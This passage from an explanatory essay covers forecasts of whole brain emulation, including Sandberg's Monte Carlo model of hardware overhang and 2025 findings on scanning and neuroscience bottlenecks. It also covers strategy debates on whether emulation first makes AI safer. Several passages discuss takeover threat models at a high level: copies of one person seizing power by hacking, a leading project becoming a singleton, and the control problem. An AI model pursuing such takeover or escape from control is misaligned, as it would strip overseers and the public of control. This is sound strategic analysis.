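| 6: also the chemicals in each part of the neuron | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
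| 8: also the states of proteins | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |

A billion-dollar project could have the hardware about 19 years earlier than a million-dollar project on the slower forecast, and 11 years earlier on the faster one. The level of detail matters more than the budget, because going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computing needed by ten thousand, while going from a million dollars to a billion multiplies the hardware by only a thousand.

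In their closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that computing power and the money to build automated scanning facilities were the most likely limits on large emulations. They thought microscopes needed only modest improvements in resolution. They called for a research push on how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, but expected the rest of computational neuroscience to need little more than to continue as usual.

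Sandberg and Bostrom could be fairly relaxed about neuroscience because an emulation does not require a theory of intelligence, only knowledge of how the brain's parts behave and connect. On this view, emulation should come with warning and little surplus hardware. But they also classed inferring function from structure among the hardest areas to forecast, because few people worked on it and it had little commercial use. This left a real possibility that neuroscience would come last.

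Even if hardware arrived last, emulation might later need much less computing. Two workshop participants thought the first emulations might need detail at level 8 or 9, but that later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. In the table, moving from level 8 to level 5 cuts the computing needed by a factor of 100,000. If researchers learned to do this within a year or two of the first emulation, they would have a large surplus of computing power without building any new machines.

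### Sandberg's hundred thousand scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely each ending was. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, which turns uncertainty about the inputs into a range of results. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program drew:

- the level of detail, centred on level 5 and usually within a level or so of it, which determined how much computing an emulation needed;
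- the hardware budget, between a million and a billion dollars, with every tenfold range equally likely;
- a future path for computing power per dollar, fitted to a random sample of historical data and eventually levelling off;
- the date when serious work on scanning whole brains would begin, at some point in the next 30 years;
- the time that scanning would then take, averaging about 10 years with a standard deviation of 10;
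- the time that neuroscience would take from the same starting date, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrived in a run once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. In the runs where it arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of these arrivals came before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, while 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last technology to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

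Sandberg warned readers to take these predictions "with a great deal of salt", because in many ways the model only combined his own guesses. For example, neuroscience finished last about four times as often as scanning, mainly because he had assumed that the time it took would vary much more. He saw no way to base that assumption on comparable projects, since nobody would know which projects were comparable until they understood the problem better. The model also left out the help that good scans would give to neuroscience. Its main use is to show how guesses affect the result, so that people who disagree with his can try their own.

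### Overshoot and its long tail

Sandberg measured the surplus by what he called overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when emulation arrives. He chose a million dollars because emulations begin to compete with human workers at roughly that price.

If hardware comes last, overshoot must lie between 0.001 and 1, because the first emulation appears as soon as the project's budget can pay for it. With a budget of a million dollars, one emulation costs a million dollars and overshoot is 1. With a budget of a billion dollars, a million dollars pays for only a thousandth of an emulation, so overshoot is 0.001.

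Electricity demand could make early emulations even scarcer. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation used much more power than a biological brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production. He thought this might hold back the early hardware-limited cases in particular. In late neuroscience-limited cases, computers had become so efficient that power was no obstacle.

If scanning or neuroscience comes last, overshoot has no such ceiling. The densest half of the scenarios had an overshoot below a thousand, but the top quarter had overshoots of at least several billion, and the top tenth at least 10¹⁶.

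The tail is so long because several large uncertainties multiply. If the brain turns out to need level 4 instead of level 5, each emulation needs a ten-thousandth as much computing. If neuroscience finishes thirty years after the hardware is ready, and computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, the surplus grows by another factor of a million. Together, these changes multiply the overshoot by ten billion. Sandberg's price paths add still more uncertainty, since by 2100 his most optimistic 5% of paths were at least 37 orders of magnitude above his most pessimistic 5%.

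Some of those paths are physically absurd. In the top 5% of them, a dollar in 2100 buys more than 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. Sandberg cited an estimate that a one-kilogram computer using single atoms as bits could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, so a dollar would have to buy about three trillion kilograms of such computers. The far end of the tail therefore reflects the method of fitting curves to past data more than it reflects anything about brains, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take it.

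A surplus of billions of emulations would not require such impossible hardware. On his median path, a dollar in 2100 buys about 8 × 10²⁶ instructions per second. If neuroscience succeeded that year and a human emulation needed the Roadmap's 10²² operations per second, a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run about 77 billion emulations. Computing power per dollar would have to keep growing about tenfold every four or five years for the rest of the century, which is optimistic but much less far-fetched.

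The model also complicates the 2010 rule that an early breakthrough is soft and a late one sharp. Runs in which neuroscience or scanning came last, which could leave a large hardware surplus, tended to produce emulation earlier than runs in which hardware came last. This was partly because Sandberg assumed that research would start within 30 years, and partly because some runs needed so much computing that sufficient hardware did not arrive until late in the century. When simulating a brain took little computing, the hardware was ready early and emulation arrived as soon as the science was done, often with hardware to spare. Without knowing how much computing a brain needs, one should therefore not assume that early emulations would be scarce.

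### Hanson's objection to the price floor

Hanson reviewed an earlier version of the model on Overcoming Bias. He welcomed the attempt but objected to its assumption that computing costs would fall until they reached a floor, by about 2040, and then never fall again. In many runs the floor was so high that nobody could ever afford an emulation. Hanson found this "crazy implausible". He could accept that physical limits would slow progress, but not that factory-made computers would forever be more expensive than brains made of proteins, which seemed far from optimal. He also objected that project budgets never grew, as if economic growth would stop too.

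The version Hanson reviewed used data on computing costs that the economist William Nordhaus had published in 2001. Sandberg's main results later came from a 2006 dataset by Koh and Magee, and he moved the Nordhaus results to an appendix. The choice of data seems to change which technology comes last:

| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation never arrives because hardware is too weak | 20% | 51% |
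| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |

The 32% figure for hardware coming last with the Nordhaus data cannot include the 51% of runs in which hardware was never good enough, so the split must cover only the runs in which emulation arrived. If runs in which hardware was never good enough also count as cases where it was the obstacle, hardware held back emulation in 65% of all runs with the first dataset and 67% with the Nordhaus data. Neuroscience came last in 28% and 25%, and scanning in 6% and 8%. The datasets disagree much less than they first appear to, because the main effect of the more pessimistic Nordhaus data was to turn late emulations into ones that never happened.

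If Hanson is right that there is no floor, most of the failed runs should eventually produce an emulation, but late and with hardware as the last technology to arrive. About two-thirds of all runs would then have no hardware surplus when emulation arrives. His point about budgets would make a surplus more likely, because richer projects could afford the hardware sooner and would more often have to wait for scanning or neuroscience.

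Sandberg also tried a version in which computing power per dollar grew exponentially without limit. The median arrival of emulation moved half a century later, to 2115, hardware was usually the last technology to arrive, and overshoot was generally mild. The delay arose because the new curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed a speed-up after 2000. Sandberg noted that a faster exponential would bring the hardware forward and make scanning and neuroscience matter more. His exponential version therefore answers Hanson's objection only in part, because the order still depends heavily on how fast computers improve.

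### What now holds emulation back

Sandberg's model counted only processing power, because he expected computers to have enough memory for an emulation many years before they were fast enough. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing does. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. In a model that included memory, hardware would presumably arrive last more often.

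Even so, computers have run simple models at close to human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It was a test of hardware rather than an emulation. Nobody had traced the brain's wiring, so the simulation's connections came from scans that divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing a huge number of neurons.

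*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues, project website) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to run its models in late 2025 could perform a little over 10²⁰ operations per second. That is enough processing power, leaving memory aside, for about a dozen such simulations. If emulation required the Roadmap's level 5, at 10²² operations per second, a single brain would need nearly a hundred times that much hardware.

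The Roadmap's slower forecast for hardware has also been much more accurate than its faster one. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer, and the fastest in 2024 performed more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that price, a million dollars bought about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The slower forecast was that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁵ by 2023, and the faster one was that it would buy 10¹⁸ by 2019. Chips built for AI do more operations per dollar because they use less precise arithmetic, which may or may not be precise enough to emulate a brain. If an emulation needs level 5 or higher, hardware could still be the last technology to arrive.

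The worm *C. elegans* provides the best evidence that hardware is not the main obstacle. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986. One modern graphics chip has more than enough power to simulate it. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw nothing to stop people from attempting to emulate an invertebrate. By 2025, models of the worm could reproduce some of its behaviour, but nobody had recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. No model of any animal scored well on every test of realism that Zanichelli and colleagues applied. Researchers have long had the hardware and wiring diagram for the worm, but they still lack the knowledge to turn them into an emulation.

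A short summary of the project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), draws the same lesson for the whole field. It names the main barrier as a lack of experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". Wiring alone does not show how strongly a synapse acts or how chemicals in the brain change its behaviour. Researchers learn this by recording living neurons and by switching some on or off to see how others respond. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then applying those rules to a scan of a larger brain.

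No such scan of a mammal exists. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of them when they released the scan. Scanning a complete human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

Money and better software should solve these problems more easily than the problems in neuroscience. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the results by hand another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have since cut the cost of checking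 to about that of imaging.

The summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. It estimates that a mouse project would cost at least a billion dollars, and that a human project would cost at least ten billion and is unlikely to start for about a decade. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

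A delay that long could create a large hardware surplus for emulation, even though there is little or none now. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, then in thirty years the money that bought OpenAI's hardware in 2025 would buy enough computing to run about 12 million of the simple brain models, or about 12,000 at level 5.

But if neuroscience comes last, people might get more warning than Hanson and Sandberg feared. Researchers have to develop their methods on small animals, whose brains are the only ones they can record almost completely. A convincing emulation of a fly would show the world that the approach works, even if hardware had been ready for decades. The next steps would require facilities that Zanichelli and colleagues compare to modern chip factories, and a government or rival company would almost certainly notice thousands of microscopes scanning one brain.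 The situation would be dangerous if somebody had already scanned a human brain for medical research and lacked only the rules for deriving function from structure. Once those rules were known, anyone with a copy of the scan and enough computers could go from emulating a fly to emulating a person very quickly.

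## Whether to bring brain emulation forward

Sandberg made the period's most definite proposal for speeding something up to avoid a hardware overhang. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he wrote that people could bring brain emulation forward by immediately working harder on scanning and the neuroscience that emulation needs. If both were ready while computing was still expensive, there would be few emulations at first.

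Funding scanning and neuroscience does not change how fast hardware improves, so it avoids the main drawback of faster chips, which tend to enlarge the surplus. If hardware was going to be the last technology ready, as it was in just over half of Sandberg's later simulations, the funding does not change the date of the first emulation. Otherwise, it brings that date forward and shrinks the surplus.

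Besides the risk that neuroscience might stall, Sandberg thought emulation research might produce insights into thinking that led to AI. He considered this relatively good, because AI would arrive early, while hardware still limited it. Someone would still have to make the AI docile, which he expected to be easier with emulations.

However, an AI that grew out of emulation research would not necessarily be short of hardware, because it might need much less than an emulation does. According to the 2008 Roadmap, an emulation that tracks the electrical activity within each neuron needs about 10²² operations a second. Bostrom's 1998 upper estimate for the brain was 10¹⁷. If a human-level AI needed 10¹⁷, a computer that could barely run one such emulation could run 100,000 AIs. If emulations could use much simpler neurons and needed only 10¹⁸ operations a second, a computer that could barely run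 one could run only ten AIs. Even so, the surplus would be smaller than if the insight that led to the AI came decades later.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Sandberg again concluded, this time with Peter Eckersley, that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They added that its safety also depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Theft would also weaken the case for hurrying, because a high price for computing does little to limit emulations that run on stolen computing time.

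Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended open research and free software for brain emulation. They argued that openness would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They thought there were some arguments that people can.

They also suggested, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. If researchers had scanned many people before emulation became possible, the first emulations would be more varied, easing Hanson's worry that copies of the first few might take most of the jobs. But hardware would keep improving while the scans waited for advances in neuroscience, so emulations could also arrive more suddenly.

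### Using emulations to build safe AI

Salamon and Shulman were interested in emulation mainly as a way to reach safe AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 conference talk on their joint work, Salamon described a world with emulations as an unstable stage. If human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so such a world would end up with AI unless it found a lasting way to stop the research. She considered four possible end states: extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one. She thought passing through emulation would probably make the good outcomes more likely.

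One reason was that emulations could give a project with a short lead much more time to work on safety. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. If a project had a four-year lead in emulation and could run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures before a rival caught up.

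As Salamon said, this argument needs plenty of hardware, but Sandberg wanted emulation to arrive before hardware was plentiful. Running an emulation a thousand times faster takes at least a thousand times as much computing power. A project that could barely afford one emulation at human speed would gain no extra thinking time from its lead. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, a project with a fixed budget would need fifteen years to afford the thousandfold speed-up. Better emulation software might provide the speed-up sooner, but it would also end the scarcity that Sandberg was counting on. Bringing emulation forward can make its arrival gentler or give its makers centuries to think, but it is hard to see how it could do both.

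Several of Salamon's other reasons would hold with less hardware. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose whom to scan and design institutions for emulations in advance. They could test an emulated person in a role, restart the emulation from a saved copy, and test it again. She compared this testing to the Panopticon, a prison design meant to keep every inmate under observation, and thought moral objections might rule the testing out. She also hoped that potentially immortal minds would think more about the long term.

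In the talk abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon argued that fast emulations doing AI research would rely more on theory and less on brute force, because they would have much more thinking time for each unit of computing power. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person, a ten-hour computer experiment would seem to take more than a year. Relying more on theory would help with Bostrom's worry that cheap hardware lets people build AI they don't understand. The argument is weaker if emulations are cheap enough for their owners to run millions of them and still have plenty of computing power left for brute force.

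The features that make emulations manageable could also make them dangerous. Salamon pointed out that a dictator could use saved copies to keep minds loyal, and that a clan of copies of one person might take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Competition might also wear away human values, as employers selected or edited minds for their skills alone. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, noted that emulations could multiply extremely rapidly if computing was abundant. He wrote that it would therefore be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were stable, loyal and humane, though the paper's title suggests he did not assume they would be.

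Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come before AI. Hardware was hard to influence. Automation could speed up brain imaging, and more research funding could help computational neuroscience, which she thought was the most likely bottleneck. But progress in hardware, imaging or neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. She concluded only that accelerating emulation was "at least worth investigating".

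In an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority thought emulation would offer a safer route to human-level AI. But participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit advised against accelerating it, even though they put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI written from scratch came first. Their main tiebreaker was that pushing emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which they thought would make success less likely. Readers of their report discussed it in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*.

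The two results are compatible, since a route can be safer and still not be worth speeding up. One reader asked whether the argument about time also counted against speeding up AI written from scratch, and another participant in the discussion confirmed that it did. The workshop's advice therefore didn't support racing towards that kind of AI instead.

In the discussion, one reader objected to Salamon's point about thinking time, saying that emulation would give the builders of unsafe AI extra time too, so it would help only if people who cared about safety controlled most of the emulations. Another replied that the race would at least be fairer. He argued that safe AI was much harder to build than unsafe AI, so its builders would need a large advantage to win without emulation, whereas a small lead in emulation might be enough. A group that dominated emulation would also have little reason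 to rush into AI, because it would already have most of the power that AI could give it. The first reader answered that "natural stupidity" might make the group rush anyway.

### Bostrom's doubts about the advantages

Bostrom examined the proposal to bring brain emulation forward in *Superintelligence*, soon after discussing faster hardware. He considered three supposed advantages of emulation over AI: people would understand its abilities better, it would inherit human motives, and it would lead to a slower takeoff.

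He found it plausible that people would at first understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, since they have long experience of human intelligence and none of human-level AI. But people cannot predict from a person's abilities how that person's mind will respond to being enlarged or rewired, whereas careful programmers might design an AI so that its behaviour stays understandable as it changes. Emulations could therefore be more predictable than AI at first but less so later.

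An emulation might have to be very accurate to have human motives. In his 2014 essay for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that he expected cruder methods to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone made a faithful copy. Even an accurate copy of a good person might behave badly after becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to rule the world. Emulations would still be more likely than AI to want the sorts of things people want, but Bostrom wrote that whether this is comforting depends on one's view of human nature.

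A slower takeoff is the possible advantage of emulation most relevant to a hardware surplus. Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect one, but he offered two possible reasons. An emulation uses computing power less efficiently than an AI could, so there might be less surplus when it arrives. An AI might also be able to combine all the available hardware into one giant mind, whereas emulations would outdo people only in speed and numbers. As with faster hardware, he considered the lower chance of a singleton a drawback of a slower takeoff.

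In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace also thought it unclear whether emulation would bring the slower transition, because progress in emulation is unusually likely to be abrupt. The takeoff could still be slow after an abrupt start if hardware were the last technology to be ready, as Hanson hoped.

### Getting neuromorphic AI instead

A push towards emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's methods without emulating a whole brain. Bostrom suggested distinguishing the two by whether a system reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or of people in general. He thought neuromorphic AI was probably the most dangerous of the three options because its builders could copy parts of the brain without understanding how the whole system works, and it would not have human motives by default.

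Bostrom used the term "technology coupling", which he credited to Shulman, for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another, either because people need the second along the way or because it is an obvious next step. Suppose emulation is the best outcome, AI written from scratch is second best and neuromorphic AI is worst. People who pursue emulation may then get neuromorphic AI, when they could have had AI written from scratch by not pursuing emulation.

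AI researchers had often borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour, as with artificial neurons and reinforcement learning, which trains a program with rewards. Emulation research would add a lot of data on the brain's wiring and better models of its circuits. Bostrom thought these could help answer questions such as how the brain stores structured information or whether the cortex has a standard processing unit. In his essay for The Conversation, he wrote that emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude emulation.

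Others doubted that brain emulation and AI were so closely linked. One reader of the 2011 workshop report argued that good models of neurons do not bring brain-like AI much closer, just as transistors do not bring ordinary AI much closer. Another answered that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that the brain shows one way to connect them. Researchers could also copy the brain's simpler parts before emulating all of it. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene discussed the question and concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Emulation need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms.

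How much progress toward brain emulation would also speed up AI probably depends on what emulation still lacks. A machine that slices and photographs brains faster is of little direct use to an AI developer. But an emulation that can learn also needs rules for how synapses change with experience, and those could be very useful to AI developers.

Bostrom suggested that anyone who wanted to promote emulation should fund scanning rather than models of neurons. Better scanning would help AI less than better neuron models would, and it would make the first emulations more likely to come from many different people. It would also make hardware more likely to be the last technology ready, which would slow the takeoff.

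But if neuroscience is the bottleneck, as Salamon suspected, better scanning will not bring emulation forward. The money would have to go to neuroscience, where the risk of helping neuromorphic AI is greatest. This is a serious problem for Sandberg's proposal, because emulation faces a large hardware surplus mainly when neuroscience is the last required technology to mature.

A later essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, allows an exception if another group has already discovered the dangerous brain algorithms but has not yet built a powerful AI with them. An emulation project could then add little dangerous information and might be worth racing to finish. Outsiders would have trouble knowing that they were in this situation.

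### Two transitions instead of one

Even if emulation arrived safely, AI would still be to come. Bostrom expected AI to be the more powerful technology in the end, because its designers would not have to keep the brain's slow communication or parts that no longer serve a purpose. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete, except as a way to preserve individual people. There are therefore probably two dangerous transitions if emulation comes first, but there may be only one if AI does.

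Let *p*₁ be the risk that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, and *p*₂ the risk from the later arrival of AI if people get through the first transition. The total risk is

*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂

The following figures are illustrative and not Bostrom's. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries a 10% risk of its own but lowers the later risk from AI to 15%. The total risk is then 10% + 90% × 15%, or 23.5%, which is higher than the original 20%. To break even, emulation would have to cut the risk from AI to about 11%.

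The result changes for someone who is more pessimistic about AI. Suppose emulation still carries a 10% risk and removes a quarter of the risk from AI, but AI would carry a 60% risk if it came first. Developing emulation first then gives a total risk of 50.5%. Under these assumptions, emulation first is safer whenever the risk of going straight to AI is above about 31%.

Bostrom saw several reasons why AI might be safer if it came after emulation. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to AI in ability than biological people are, so they should find it easier to control. He did not give this much weight, because the gap could still be wide, but thought it would matter more if the emulations were also smarter than most people. Like Salamon, he also thought the leading project could use its lead to work on the control problem. With a six-month lead and emulations running 100,000 times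 faster than people, it could have 50,000 years of thinking time. If it used those six months to become a singleton, it could work on the problem for as long as it liked.

All of these benefits depend on enough hardware to run emulations fast or in large numbers. If emulation came early, as Sandberg hoped, people would have to wait for more hardware before they got much help from it, and AI might arrive during the wait. The benefits would be largest if emulation arrived when there was a large hardware surplus, but its arrival would then be more dangerous. In the notation above, bringing emulation forward probably lowers *p*₁, but it could raise *p*₂ if AI follows quickly.

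The chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead raises the total risk. Suppose neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk and replaces both other transitions. The table shows the total risk if a push for emulation succeeds in changing which technology comes first. Emulation lowers the later risk from AI to 15% in one column, as before, and to 5% in the other.

| Chance that the push produces neuromorphic AI first | Total risk if later AI carries 15% | Total risk if later AI carries 5% |
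|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 25.1% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 26.8% | 22.3% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 26.1% |

Going straight to AI carries a 20% risk in this example, so the push is a mistake in every row of the middle column. In the right-hand column, it is worthwhile only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI is below about 35%. A push too weak to change the order of arrival would leave the risk close to 20%, so a modest research programme would do less good or harm than the table shows.

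### When promoting emulation would make sense

Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the later arrival of AI safer, but that it was very unclear whether the total risk would be lower. Promoting emulation was most attractive, in his view, to someone who:

- is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI;
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a world with several competing powers or the risks of a second transition;
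- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes;
- wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

Speeding up emulation changes which technology arrives first only if AI would otherwise have come first by a small margin. If emulation was going to come first anyway, extra funding makes it arrive sooner, which reduces both the hardware surplus and the time to prepare. If AI was far ahead, the funding achieves little, except perhaps to speed up AI further through neuromorphic research.

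Bostrom included the last condition because emulation would come with more warning than AI, and he was confident in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. Speeding it up would therefore matter mainly if AI also took a long time. Funding emulation might suit someone who wanted superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but feared that funding AI directly would bring it too soon. Bostrom thought the dates were too uncertain for this to matter much. These arguments all take the impersonal perspective. From the person-affecting perspective, he thought faster progress towards emulation was desirable, as he did with hardware.

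Since then, AI has advanced much faster than emulation, and the timing condition no longer seems to hold. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that investing in emulation before human-level AI is probably not cost-effective. In its very simple calculation for a $100 million investment, most of the value comes from one narrow scenario, in which emulations greatly reduce existential risk and a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. The essay describes both as unlikely.

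The idea still has supporters, though their reasons are closer to Salamon's than to Sandberg's. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad, who thought it might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. The plan appeals to supporters because emulated AI safety researchers could work faster than biological ones, without anyone having to slow AI down. A large stock of cheap computers would help this plan, whereas Sandberg had wanted emulation to arrive before such a stock existed.
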